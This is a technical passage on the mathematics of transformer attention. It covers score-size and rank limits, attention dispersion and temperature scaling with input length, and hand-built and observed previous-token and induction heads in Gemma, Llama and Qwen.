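This bound is exponential in d, but the theorem's two examples guarantee only about 7 patterns at d = 20 and 11 at d = 75. Capacity depends heavily on the size of the scores. With β = 1, d = 64 and p = 0.001, the formula guarantees about 5 patterns if each has length √63, and about 1.7 million if each is three times as long. A pattern's dot product with itself is 63 in the first case and 567 in the second. Both are far above the 13 that a typical row needed for 1,024 random keys, so the guarantee is very conservative, at least for attention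 that starts from an exact query.

The gap inequality bounds the retrieval error. Let Δ be the difference between a pattern's dot product with itself and its largest dot product with any other pattern, and let M be the greatest length of any pattern. If the query equals the pattern, the other N − 1 patterns receive a total weight of at most (N−1)e^(−βΔ), and moving that weight away from the target shifts the output by at most 2M(N−1)e^(−βΔ). Ramsauer and colleagues allow the query to differ from the pattern by up to 1/(2βM). This changes the target's score lead over each other pattern by at most 1, which multiplies the bound by e.

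### Attention disperses as the input grows

A head with a fixed limit on its scores cannot stay sharp at every length. If the spread of its scores never exceeds δ, every weight in a row of n tokens lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n, so all weights shrink towards zero as n grows. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion.

They prove that attention must spread out as the input gets longer if a transformer's input vectors come from a finite set. Those vectors lie in a bounded region, which a continuous feedforward layer maps to another bounded region. An attention layer only averages vectors, so its output is bounded too. The queries and keys in every layer are therefore bounded regardless of the number of tokens, and so are their dot products. Rotary embedding doesn't change this, because rotation preserves length. The theorem doesn't cover ALiBi, whose penalty grows without limit as tokens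 get further apart, so a head with ALiBi can keep a fixed share of its attention on nearby tokens at any length.

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across heads, it ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 in Gemma 2B, averaging 5.7, and from 0.1 to 32.7 in Gemma 7B, averaging 5.8. A head needs a spread of at least 12.9 to give one key among 4,000 a weight of 0.99. A head with Gemma 2B's average spread can give a single token a weight of at most about 0.07, though the heads with the largest spreads could still be sharp.

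Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, but fell to 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. The attention became visibly more even as the sets grew. Lowering the temperature whenever a row's weights were too spread out raised accuracy only to 57.7% on sets of 1,024 and 14.0% on sets of 16,384. Sharper attention helps only if the right item has the highest score, and in larger sets a wrong item often scored highest.

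### How fast β should grow with length

Several methods for long inputs multiply the scores by a factor that increases with n. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists Qwen, SSMax and SWAN-GPT, whose factors grow as log n, and YaRN, whose factor grows as (log n)². In SSMax each head learns its own multiple of log n, and Qwen applies its factor only beyond its training length.

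Chen and colleagues derive a critical rate in a simplified head where token vectors of length one serve as queries, keys and values. Any two different tokens have the same dot product ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. A token then leads all others in its own row by β(1 − ρ). If β = c ln n, the total weight of the competitors relative to the token itself is about

n · e^(−β(1−ρ)) = n^(1 − c(1−ρ))

This goes to infinity if c is below 1/(1 − ρ) and to zero if c is above it. Below the threshold, attention becomes nearly uniform and, without a residual connection (which adds a layer's input to its output), one layer makes all tokens point in the same direction. The gradient that flows back through the attention also vanishes. Above the threshold, each token attends only to itself, and exactly at the threshold, half of its attention goes to itself. With ρ = 0.5 and 1,024 tokens, the critical β is 13.9.

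Exactly equal dot products require at least n − 1 dimensions, so Chen and colleagues also let the dot products vary between ρ₁ and ρ₂, which allows d to be much smaller than n. The uniform regime then ends no earlier than c = 1/(1 − ρ₁), and the sharp regime begins by c = 1/(1 − ρ₂). Under further assumptions, they find a middle regime in which each token attends to a small group of others. They regard the sharp regime as a failure because the head only copies each token to itself. If each query matched the previous token's key instead, the sharp regime would produce a previous-token head.

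Other arrangements of the keys lead to different rates. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, study a fixed query and keys drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. No key matches the query exactly, so the closest key has to beat others that are almost as close. Softmax gives comparable weight to keys within a distance of about 1/√β of the query, and the number of keys in that region is of order n β^(−(d−1)/2). Setting this number to one gives a critical β of order

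n^(2/(d−1))

On a circle, the critical β grows as n², the same rate as for evenly spaced keys. In 64 dimensions it grows as n^0.032, so increasing the input from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens raises it by only about 17%. When β grows at the critical rate, a few of the nearest keys keep noticeable weights, which vary from one random draw to the next. If the keys lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, the surface's dimension determines the rate. A head with d = 64 whose keys vary in only a few directions may therefore need β to grow much faster than n^0.032.

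*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* gives one formula for these rates. Let N(t) be the number of keys whose scores, before multiplication by β, lie within t of the highest, counting the highest itself. The critical scale for β is the largest value of ln N(t)/t over all t > 0. As n grows, the two largest weights become indistinguishable if β is much smaller than this scale, and one key receives all the attention if β is much larger.

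When the dot products between different keys all equal ρ, all n keys score within 1 − ρ of the target, so the critical scale is ln(n)/(1 − ρ), in agreement with Chen and colleagues. For 1,024 keys evenly spaced on a circle, the target and its two neighbours score within 0.0000188 of the target, so the critical scale is ln(3)/0.0000188, or about 58,000. For random directions in 64 dimensions, about half of the keys score within 1 of the target, so the critical scale is about 6. To give the target a weight of 0.99, β must be several times the critical scale for the circle and about twice the critical scale for the random keys.

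Measurements on trained models do not support a universal log n rule either. When β was set proportional to a power of log n, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted long texts best with a power of about 2.5 for inputs of 16,384 tokens and 2 for 32,768. Estimates of these powers from counting the gaps between its attention scores were 2.3 and about 1.75. For a 124-million-parameter model that learned a separate β for each position during training, the best-fitting powers were 0.35 to 0.46, and the estimates from counting gaps were 0.52 to 0.69.

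In both models, the gap counts correctly predicted whether the power was above or below one. The exact powers are less certain, because ln n rises only from 4.2 to 6.9 between 64 and 1,024 tokens, so quite different powers can fit similar data. The theory also guarantees agreement only as n goes to infinity.

### Normalised and clipped queries and keys

Some models rescale every query and key to a fixed length before comparing them. This caps β, which limits how sharp the attention can be. If both vectors have length √d and the head divides their dot product by √d, then β is √d, which is 8 for d = 64 and about 11.3 for d = 128.

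By the lower limit derived above, a head that must attend to each of 1,024 keys in turn can then give at least one of them no more than 75% of the attention when it is the target at d = 64, or 98.8% at d = 128. With 131,072 tokens and d = 128, this maximum falls to 38%. These limits apply to any arrangement of the keys. Models can avoid them by multiplying the normalised vectors by a learned factor, but if that factor is fixed after training, attention can still disperse on longer inputs.

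Most transformers normalise the token vectors before each attention layer but not the weight matrices, so larger weights can still enlarge the scores. Veličković and colleagues show that the spread of the scores is at most twice the product of four numbers: the largest singular values of W_Q and W_K, and the greatest lengths of the vectors they multiply. If those lengths are fixed, a head can raise this limit only through larger weights.

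Clipping the scores to the range from −b to b limits their spread to 2b. For one of 1,024 tokens to receive a weight of 0.99, b must be at least 5.8, and at that minimum every other token must score about −b. Clipping can also create ties. With b = 6, scores of 7 and 9 both become 6, so neither key can receive more than half of the attention.

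## Previous-token and induction heads built by hand from low-rank circuits

So far the queries and keys could be any vectors, but a real head must compute them from token vectors with two fixed weight matrices. We can construct these matrices by hand for two kinds of head, the previous-token head and the induction head, and compare the rank of their scores with how large those scores must be.

### The exact target

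The ideal previous-token pattern has rank n − 1 because its first two rows are equal, but the pattern softmax produces under a causal mask has rank n.

The extra unit of rank has no practical meaning. Suppose every token after the first gives 0.99 of its attention to its predecessor and 0.01 to itself. The determinant of the n × n attention matrix is then 0.01^(n−1). For 1,024 tokens, the smallest singular value is below 10^−2000, while the other 1,023 lie between 0.98 and 1.44.

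A head in the first layer cannot approach the previous-token pattern without position information. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* with a three-token input, a start marker followed by the same word twice. The two copies have equal keys, so the third token attends equally to both and gives the second less than half of its attention. The proof covers one head on its own, but earlier layers can in principle work out positions from the causal mask and pass them on.

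### Positions on a circle

Let every token vector contain the two numbers cos(iθ) and sin(iθ), where i is the token's position and θ = 2π/n. The key matrix W_K copies these two numbers. The query matrix W_Q copies them too, but turns them back by the angle θ. With suitable scaling, the score is

S_ij = β cos((i − 1 − j)θ)

which is highest at j = i − 1. The product W_QᵀW_K is a 2-by-2 rotation surrounded by zeros, so the QK circuit has rank 2, and so do the scores.

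The previous-token head needs the β of about 281,000 calculated earlier to give the previous token a weight of 0.99 among 1,024 tokens. The causal mask doesn't help, because the two closest competitors, the current token and the one two steps back, are both visible.

Spacing the positions more widely lowers the scores of the target's neighbors, but some distant keys then score almost as high as the target. If each step turns the key by one radian, the keys next to the target score 0.46β below it. The key 45 tokens back is 44 steps from the target, and 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns, so that key scores only 0.00016β below the target. The key 711 tokens back scores about two billionths of β below it.

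### Rotary embedding with identical queries and keys

Rotary embedding (RoPE) rotates each pair of coordinates at its own speed, so when one pair happens to match at the wrong offset, the others can correct for it. In the construction of Barbero and colleagues, every token has the same query ψ and the same key, which is ψ rotated forward by one step in each pair. The query and key can come from a bias or from a component that all token vectors share, so the attention scores don't depend on the text's content.

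At position j, RoPE turns the key by j steps. Together with the step already built into it, that makes j + 1, which equals the query's rotation exactly when j = i − 1. For d = 64 the score is a sum over 32 pairs,

S_ij = a₁ cos((i − j − 1)g₁) + … + a₃₂ cos((i − j − 1)g₃₂)

where g_k is the speed of pair k, and the amplitude a_k is the squared length of ψ in that pair, after division by √d. At i − j = 1 every cosine equals 1. No other offset reaches this maximum, because the speeds are algebraic numbers and no nonzero whole multiple of one can equal a whole number of turns. The same construction works for any other offset if we turn the key by that many steps.

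Cheng and colleagues write the general case with a phase in each cosine. The phase is the angle between the query and the key in that pair, and the phases together determine which offset gets the highest score.

To find out how large the scores must be, take the usual speeds, which fall from 1 radian per token by a factor of 10,000^(1/32), or about 1.33, from each pair to the next. Let all amplitudes equal a. The target's lead over a key that is s steps away from it is

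a · [(1 − cos(s g₁)) + … + (1 − cos(s g₃₂))]

For s = 1, the first five of the 32 terms are 0.460, 0.268, 0.154, 0.088 and 0.050, and all 32 add up to 1.08. The lead is 3.70a for s = 2 and 6.41a for s = 3. At greater distances it keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of s, with fluctuations.

Only the two adjacent keys therefore matter. A weight of 0.99 on the target requires 2e^(−1.08a) = 1/99, which gives a = 4.9. The target's score is 32a, or about 156. This score hardly depends on the length of the input, because keys thousands of tokens away score much lower than the adjacent ones. Near 156, bfloat16 can represent every whole number, which is precise enough for the target's lead of 5.3 over the adjacent keys.

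Each cosine adds at most 2 to the rank of the scores, so 32 pairs give a rank of up to 64. The eight fastest pairs contribute 1.07 of the 1.08 lead, so a head that uses only these has scores of rank 16 and needs a target score of about 40. The slower pairs protect against distant offsets where all the fast ones happen to line up again. By a rough estimate, this is unlikely among 1,024 offsets but likely among 131,072.

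### One dimension is enough under a causal mask

With one-dimensional keys and no mask, at most two keys can ever win. The causal mask changes this, because each query then faces a different set of keys. Let

k_j = (−1)^j · j and q_i = −(−1)^i

The keys are −1, 2, −3, 4, −5 and so on, and the queries alternate between 1 and −1. For the first five tokens we get

| Token | Query | Scores of the visible keys | Highest-scoring key |
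|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1, −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1, 2, −3 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 1, −2, 3, −4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | −1, 2, −3, 4, −5 | 4 |

In general, the previous token scores i − 1, the current token scores −i, and the highest-scoring other token, three steps back, scores i − 3. The construction works because the two newest keys are always the ends of the interval that the visible keys span, and the sign of the query selects the end that belongs to the previous token. Without the mask, all odd-numbered tokens in this example would attend to token 4 and all even-numbered tokens to token 5.

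The target's score exceeds the next highest by 2 at every position from the fourth onwards. After multiplication by β, the competitors' total weight relative to the target is close to e^(−2β) + e^(−4β) + …, so a β of 2.3 gives every token's predecessor an attention weight of at least 0.99 at any sequence length. But the scores themselves grow with position, and at token 1,024 they range from about −2,360 to 2,360.

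No rank-one design can do much better. Every key except the last must get the highest score from the next token's query, so it must lie beyond all earlier keys on one side. A weight of 0.99 requires that score to exceed each of the others by at least ln 99 = 4.6. If no query is longer than Q, each new key must widen the interval the keys span by at least 4.6/Q. After 1,023 keys the interval is at least 4,696/Q wide, and the alternating keys come within 1% of this limit.

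Rounding breaks the construction well before 1,024 tokens. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even whole numbers, so −259 and −261 both round to −260, and at token 262 the head cannot distinguish the previous token, 261, from token 259.

Ziming Liu's *Sparse attention 4* (2026) describes a related use of signs in a toy model, a single attention layer trained to copy the second-to-last of four tokens using two-dimensional vectors. Along one direction, the position vector of the token to copy became negative and the other three became positive. The QK circuit gave higher scores to positions with opposite signs, so the last token attended mainly to its predecessor. The model only had to do this for one query position, which is much easier than doing it for every row. Liu suggests that one-dimensional position vectors should be enough if attention used a better comparison than the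 dot product. With the alternating keys and a causal mask, the dot product is enough too, though the scores become very large.

The three designs compare as follows, for a weight of at least 0.99 on the previous token:

| Design | Rank of the scores | Largest score, 1,024 tokens | Largest score, 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating keys, causal mask | 1 | 2,360 | 302,000 |
| Keys on a circle | 2 | 281,000 | 4.6 billion |
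| RoPE, 32 equal pairs | up to 64 | 156 | 156 |

All three approach the same attention matrix. With a higher score rank, smaller scores are enough to get close to it, but the rank of the result stays the same. The alternating keys do better than the circle despite their lower rank because they use the mask.

### The two stages of an induction head

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If the text contains A followed by B and then A again, the head at the second A attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. One layer isn't enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, B and the second A initially share no information. Another head must first add information about A to B's vector.

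A previous-token head in an earlier layer does that by copying the code of each token's predecessor into the token's vector, so the vector of B also holds a record of A. In the second stage, the query comes from the current token's own code and the key comes from the record. The second A therefore matches the record stored at B. The value pathway then copies B's own code to the output.

The record must be distinguishable from the token's own code. If the first head added the code of A to B's vector unchanged, a later A would match not only B but also every earlier A. One remedy is to divide the token vector into blocks. Suppose one block of 64 numbers holds the token's own code c, and a second block, empty at first, receives the predecessor's code from the first head. W_Q reads the first block and W_K reads the second, so the score of token s for the current token t is

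S_ts = β c_t · c_(s−1)

The QK circuit is then a 64-by-64 identity matrix that connects the two blocks, and its rank is 64.

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, use overlapping codes instead of blocks. Their first head multiplies the predecessor's code by a random matrix M before adding it. In a high-dimensional space, M turns any code into one that is nearly perpendicular to the original and to all other codes. If e_k is the code of vocabulary item k, their second QK circuit is

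Σ e_k (M e_k)ᵀ

which gives a high score when the query contains e_k and the key contains M e_k. Overlap has a cost, because the head also compares parts of the vectors that it ought to ignore, and each such comparison adds a random number to the score. With 64-dimensional queries and keys, these random numbers are typically about an eighth as large as a correct match, so separate blocks are safer at this size.

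Bietti and colleagues also tested whether the second layer is necessary. They generated character sequences in which certain characters kept the same successor throughout a sequence but had different successors in different sequences. When these characters were the same in every sequence, a two-layer transformer predicted more than 99% of their successors after the first occurrence. A one-layer transformer predicted about 55%.

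### Matching a large vocabulary in 64 dimensions

The codes of a 50,000-token vocabulary cannot all be perpendicular in 64 dimensions, but codes in random directions are nearly perpendicular, which is enough for the second stage. A token's code typically has a dot product of about 0.49 with the most similar of the other 49,999 codes, compared with 1 with itself. The closest of all 1.25 billion pairs has a dot product of only about 0.66.

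Only tokens in the current input compete for attention, so the β needed doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary. If the input contains 1,024 different tokens, the calculation for random keys applies unchanged, and a β of about 13 gives the matching position 0.99 of the attention.

Adler (2025) proves in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* that codes of random signs also work, with length growing only as log N for N items.

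### A random sequence repeated once

Researchers test for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, which knowledge of language doesn't help predict. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines the heads by their behaviour on such sequences. The hand-built head's attention matrix is easy to work out for this input.

Take m different random tokens, repeat them once, and put a start marker in front. For m = 3 the input is a marker followed by A B C A B C. At the second A, the head looks for a token whose record is A and finds the first B. At the second B it finds the first C. At the second C it finds the second A, which comes directly after the first C. The rows of the second copy are therefore

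```
     mark  A  B  C  A  B  C
A     0    0  1  0  0  0  0
B     0    0  0  1  0  0  0
C     0    0  0  0  1  0  0
```

Each row selects a different token, the one m − 1 places back, so this half of the matrix is a permutation matrix apart from columns of zeros. It has rank m.

The marker is needed because the first token of an input has no predecessor. The previous-token head makes that token attend to itself, so its record is its own code. If the input began with A instead of the marker, the second A would match two records, one at the first A and one at the first B, and would split its attention between them.

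In the first copy, no record matches and all scores are small random numbers, so attention would spread over all visible tokens. To prevent this, we can use one of the 64 dimensions to give the marker a fixed score, higher than chance similarities but lower than a true match. All tokens of the first copy then attend to the marker. A β of about 20 is enough for weights of 0.99 in both halves, compared with 13 without this default.

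With m = 512, the input has 1,025 tokens, and the ideal attention matrix has rank 513. The second copy contributes 512, and the rows that attend to the marker together contribute 1. The scores have rank at most 64.

### Tokens that recur more often

If a token has occurred several times before, every position after an earlier copy holds the same record. These positions get exactly the same score, so the head divides its attention evenly among them at any β.

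*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses an input of this kind, in which 50 random tokens occur four times in the same order. Its test score for a head is based on the attention from each token to all the positions that followed its earlier copies. In the hand-built head, a token in the second copy has one such position, a token in the third copy has two, and a token in the fourth has three. For each of the 50 tokens, the weights form the table

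```
 1    0    0
1/2  1/2   0
1/3  1/3  1/3
```

This is the running average that a causal mask produces from equal scores. Its rank is 3, so the last three copies still contribute an exact rank of 150. But its squared singular values are unequal, at about 1.49, 0.27 and 0.07, so the 50 strongest directions account for 81% of their sum. Reaching 90% takes 79 directions, compared with 135 for a permutation matrix of the same size.

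Without a mask, all copies of a token would have identical rows, so even the exact rank would be at most 50.

The number of significant directions thus depends more on the number of different tokens than on the length of the input. In ordinary English text, a word such as "the" may occur dozens of times, and the rows for its later occurrences all average over nearly the same positions. The head could break the ties by slightly favouring recent positions. In the repeated sequence, every row from the second copy onwards would then select only the latest matching position, and the 150 rows would again select 150 different tokens.

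### How many arbitrary pairings a QK circuit can hold

Matching a token with a record of itself is a special case, because one linear map works for the whole vocabulary. In Bietti and colleagues' formula, the sum of e_k e_kᵀ over many random codes is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the circuit is close to a multiple of Mᵀ. The circuit contains nothing specific to any one token, and adding tokens to the vocabulary doesn't use up its capacity.

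A head may also have to match tokens with unrelated partners, such as countries with their capitals. The circuit then has to store each pairing separately. Let the token vectors have L entries, and give each of N tokens a partner whose code is independent of its own. The simplest circuit adds up one product for every pairing and projects the result to rank d. The correct partner of a token gets a score of about 1. Every other stored pairing adds a random number of size about 1/√(dL) to each score, so together they add noise of about

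√(N/(dL))

With the original transformer's sizes, d = 64 and L = 512, the noise is 0.17 for 1,000 pairings, so most correct partners still score clearly higher than the wrong ones. For 50,000 pairings the noise is 1.2, which is too large to distinguish the correct scores. However, the same rank-64 circuit could match each of the 50,000 tokens with copies of itself.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that this kind of circuit works when dL exceeds N by a factor that grows as a power of log N. For a full-rank circuit, L² replaces dL in this condition. In either case, the capacity is nearly proportional to the number of parameters. A circuit can hold more than L pairings only if its codes are not all perpendicular, since there is room for only L perpendicular codes. Nichani and colleagues trained full-rank circuits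 to store as many pairings as possible with at least 99% accuracy, and the number stored grew with L², as predicted.

Counting bits shows why no other circuit can do much better. A list that assigns a different partner to each of 50,000 tokens takes about 708,000 bits. A circuit of rank 64 with L = 512 has 61,440 free parameters, so each parameter would have to store about 11.5 bits. Adler uses this argument to derive a lower bound for whole layers. If a layer has to recognise a partner for each of N items, the key dimensions of its heads must sum to at least order (N/L) log N.

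Adler's experiments agree with this rate. They used 64 to 512 items, each with a fixed random vector of 16 to 64 numbers and one randomly assigned partner. Adler trained only the query and key matrices and a threshold for deciding whether a score counted as a match. The smallest total key dimension that gave nearly perfect recognition grew in proportion to (N/L) log N.

Splitting the dimensions among several heads also helped. One wide head often failed at every width Adler tried, while several narrow heads, with a median of 11 dimensions each, succeeded. Adler attributes this to interference between pairings stored in the same head. In this design, a single head needs about (N/L)² log N dimensions, while N/L heads need only about log N each. Other single-head designs might do better. The experiments took the highest score over all heads instead of applying softmax. With softmax, the layers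 needed more dimensions, but several heads still did better than one.

The difference between a shared rule and stored pairings also applies to positions. Bietti and colleagues give every position an unrelated random vector p_t, and their previous-token head is a sum of products that stores one pairing of p_t with p_(t−1) for each position. By the estimate above, with d = 64 and L = 512, the noise is 0.18 for 1,024 positions and 2 for 131,072, so the design fails on long inputs. If positions are placed on a circle or encoded with RoPE, "one step back" is the same rotation everywhere, so the circuit doesn't need to store these pairings. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) similarly avoids storing them by using vectors for relative positions, so the first head only has to detect the single vector for a distance of one.

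## Previous-token and induction heads observed in trained models

The hand-built RoPE head gives every token the same query and key, so only the rotation distinguishes positions. Many previous-token heads in current language models come close to this design. Before rotation, their queries or keys are almost constant across tokens, even though the weight matrices that produce them have high rank. GPT-2 small, an older model without RoPE, relies on the causal mask to produce a similar attention pattern.

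### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

Cheng and colleagues searched three open models, Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for heads that attend a fixed number of steps back. They ran the models on 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a collection of long documents with questions, and cut each prompt to 6,000 tokens. For every head and every distance, they averaged the weight that a token gives to the token that many steps before it. They counted a head if this average reached 0.1 for at least one distance. They excluded the first four tokens, which receive large weights regardless of their content.

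The heads that passed attend zero to four steps back. At distance one, the published lists contain 39 of Gemma's 448 heads, 50 of Llama's 1,024 and 86 of Qwen's 784. At distance four, they contain one, one and three. Uniform attention would give an average weight of about 0.0015, so the threshold of 0.1 is a clear signal, but a head can pass and still send nine tenths of its attention elsewhere. The average also doesn't show how the weight varies between positions. A head that scores 0.33 at distance one might give the previous token a third of its attention at every position, or all of its attention at a third of positions.

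The patterns persist without meaningful text. Cheng and colleagues repeated the measurement on 500 prompts of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and most heads kept more than half of their average weight at the same distance. Many became sharper, perhaps because real text contains other tokens worth attending to. They conclude that the behaviour is intrinsic to the architecture, but most heads in the same models have the same architecture and no such pattern, so it would be safer to call the behaviour intrinsic to the trained weights.

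They then counted how many singular directions the queries and keys need, before rotation, to cover 95% of the sum of squared singular values. For six of the heads at distance one (L0H7 is head 7 of layer 0, counting from zero), the results are

| Head | Previous-token weight, real text | Same, random tokens | Directions in queries | Directions in keys | Directions in W_Q | Directions in W_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
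| Gemma L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 122 | 135 |
| Gemma L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.741 | 20 | 18 | 221 | 203 |
| Llama L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 1 | 6 | 61 | 62 |
| Llama L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 1 | 23 | 80 | 98 |
| Qwen L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 1 | 33 | 109 | 105 |
| Qwen L0H6 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 3 | 1 | 90 | 107 |

The head dimension is 256 in Gemma and 128 in the other two models. In each model, the first direction holds more than 90% of the total for either the queries or the keys, averaged over the heads that passed. The token vectors entering these six heads need between 180 and 408 directions, so the near-constancy doesn't come from the input alone.

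The small number of active query directions doesn't come from the weight matrices alone. W_Q in Llama's L14H26 needs 80 directions, although the head's queries on these prompts might suggest that it has rank one. The singular values of W_Q describe its effect on every possible input, while actual token vectors share a large common component that W_Q happens to amplify. A few active directions on given prompts therefore don't prove that the weight matrix is low-rank.

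Gemma's L0H7 is the closest to the ideal pattern. On random tokens, it gives 0.999 of its attention to the previous token, though its score matrix has rank at most 256. For 6,000 tokens, the best rank-256 approximation of such an attention matrix captures only about 4% of the sum of squared singular values, so the scores before softmax could not closely approximate this pattern. The other heads in the table attend less sharply, at least on real text.

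### Where the constant queries and keys come from

Cheng and colleagues explain the near-constancy only for the first layer, where the input is still just the token vectors. In Gemma and Llama these vectors lie roughly on a cone, so they all make about the same angle with a common axis. The matrices W_Q and W_K strongly amplify a direction close to that axis. Every token then has nearly the same component along the amplified direction, and the parts that differ from token to token stay small.

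To test this, they projected the whole vocabulary onto the dominant direction of each matrix and divided the standard deviation of the projections by their mean. The ratio was 4% to 8% for three heads in Gemma and 8% to 34% for four in Llama. For a random direction, it was about 950% in Gemma and 1,300% in Llama, because the projections average close to zero. The cone therefore describes Gemma's vectors well and Llama's less closely.

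Qwen gets constant keys from its biases, the fixed vectors that it adds to all queries and keys. In L0H6 the key bias has length 467, while the part of the key that depends on the token has an average length of 7. For queries, the lengths are 13.5 and 6.4. (One sentence of the paper has this comparison the wrong way round, but its tables and its conclusion agree.)

Without RoPE, a key bias does not affect attention, because it adds the same number to every score in a row and softmax cancels it. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) point this out for GPT-2 in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. RoPE rotates the bias by a different angle at each position, so its dot product with a query varies with distance and softmax no longer cancels it. Qwen's large key bias can therefore supply most of the position signal.

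Content can still affect the scores when the first direction has 99.9% of the total. In L0H6, a typical query has a length of about 15. Multiplying this by 7 and dividing by √128 gives about 9, which is the most that a key's content can change its score. If the directions are unrelated, the typical change is slightly below 1. That is small compared with what the bias could contribute, but the hand-built RoPE head needs a lead of only about 5 over the adjacent keys for a weight of 0.99. Content can therefore matter whenever the position signal separates two neighbours only narrowly.

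When the queries and keys are nearly constant, the score depends almost entirely on distance, through a sum of cosines that each have a phase. Cheng and colleagues checked that the lengths of the vectors are also steady. Averaged over heads, the variation in length across tokens is at most 12% of the mean.

### Removing rotation speeds and weight directions

The measurements so far are correlations, which cannot show that the fast rotations cause the peak. Cheng and colleagues therefore intervened on the rotation. They divided the 64 rotation speeds into a fast, a medium and a slow band of 21 or 22 each, and switched off the rotation for six coordinate pairs in one band at a time. An unrotated pair with constant queries and keys adds the same number to every score, so the change mainly removes that pair's position signal. The average weight on the previous token became

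| Head | Original | Six fast pairs off | Six medium pairs off | Six slow pairs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Gemma L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Llama L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Qwen L13H13 | 0.664 | 0.108 | 0.629 | 0.654 |

For most of these heads, the fast pairs are clearly necessary. This agrees with the hand-built RoPE head, where the eight fastest of 32 pairs supplied nearly all of the target's lead over the adjacent keys. The paper also credits the medium band, but with the usual speeds, a pair from this band turns by less than 0.05 radians per token, so it can hardly separate neighbouring keys. It may still help distinguish the target from distant keys. About fifteen medium pairs keep rotating in this test, which is enough to hide such an effect.

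Gemma's L19H13 and L13H3 are harder to interpret. Each head's weight falls by the same amount whichever band loses its rotation, so the drop isn't evidence for any one band. In Gemma's L0H1, each of the three changes raised the average weight at distance four from 0.10 to about 0.17.

In a second intervention, Cheng and colleagues tested whether the inactive directions of the weight matrices matter. For heads whose W_Q or W_K uses few directions on LongBench v2 prompts, they deleted the little-used directions and ran the smaller models on LongBench, a set of 21 long-text tasks. In Qwen, one setting removed 6.5% of all query and key parameters, and the average score went from 37.80 to 37.84. In Llama, removing 5.9% lowered the average from 38.60 to 38.00.

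The averages hide a drop in code scores, from 49.3 to 36.0 for Llama and from 63.7 to 57.1 for Qwen. Several other task types improved. Directions that seem inactive on one set of prompts can evidently matter on another. The intervention also left most of the query and key parameters in place, so it provides little evidence about heads that use many directions.

### Distances of hundreds or thousands of tokens

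Some heads also favour tokens much further back. Cheng and colleagues searched distances from 500 to 5,000 tokens and found such heads in Llama and Qwen. For this search they lowered the threshold to 0.001, which is five times the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly over 5,000 tokens. Gemma's context was too short to include.

The attention weights are tiny. The strongest example in their table, Qwen's L6H2, gives an average weight of 0.0075 to the token 2,294 steps back, or 0.023 on random text. Calling such a head "dominant" at that distance overstates its effect, since over 97% of its attention goes to other tokens in both cases. As with short distances, the queries or keys are close to rank one, and the pattern persists on random tokens.

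Many of these heads favour a series of distances. Llama's L0H29 has peaks at 563 to 566, 619 to 621, 689 to 690 and many others up to 3,574. A sum of cosines should produce such peaks, because the fast pairs nearly realign at many distances. The distant peaks may therefore be by-products of a rotation that serves some other purpose, and the measurements don't show that the models use them.

Cheng and colleagues tested 24 heads at long distances. Switching off six fast pairs lowered the weight in all 24, while switching off six medium pairs raised it in 15, in one case from 0.0036 to 0.0103. The medium pairs therefore reduce these peaks more often than they create them.

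### A training theorem and its assumptions

Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can produce a previous-token head. Their model has two attention layers with one head each. A prompt alternates between inputs and answers, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and ends with an input whose answer the model must predict. Each input is one of K perpendicular vectors, and each answer is its dot product with a hidden vector that changes from prompt to prompt. Training produces the two-stage mechanism of an induction head, in which the previous-token head copies each input into the vector of its answer.

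Every token vector contains the same fixed component, which puts the vectors on a cone. Training changes only the first layer's query matrix, then only the second layer's. The other weights are fixed at values that suit the solution. Under these conditions, the first layer learns to give the preceding token an attention weight of at least 1 − ε, where ε is of order 1/√N for a prompt of N tokens. The second layer then concentrates on the matching answers, and the prediction error becomes small. The number of training steps grows only polynomially with N and K.

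The proof assumes that the rotation speeds make the sum of the cosines, without phases, approximate a single pulse. This pulse equals C₁ + C₂ at distance zero and C₂ at every other distance up to N. The error is at most L·C₁/N, where L is a constant. Training then moves the pulse to distance one.

The rank bound makes this assumption hard to satisfy. A table of such sums, with one row and one column per token, has rank at most d. Subtracting C₂ from every entry changes the rank by at most one, and dividing by C₁ then gives a table that differs from the identity matrix by at most L/N in each entry. By Alon's argument about tables close to the identity, its rank must be nearly N. With L = 1 and N = 1,024, the rank is above 1,000. The head's dimension d would therefore have to be about as large as N, but the theorem also assumes that N is much larger than d.

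For long prompts, both conditions can hold only if L grows with N until the error is at least about C₁/√d. For d = 128, that is 9% of the pulse. Every update in the proof carries an error term proportional to this tolerance, so it isn't obvious that the argument still holds when the tolerance is this large.

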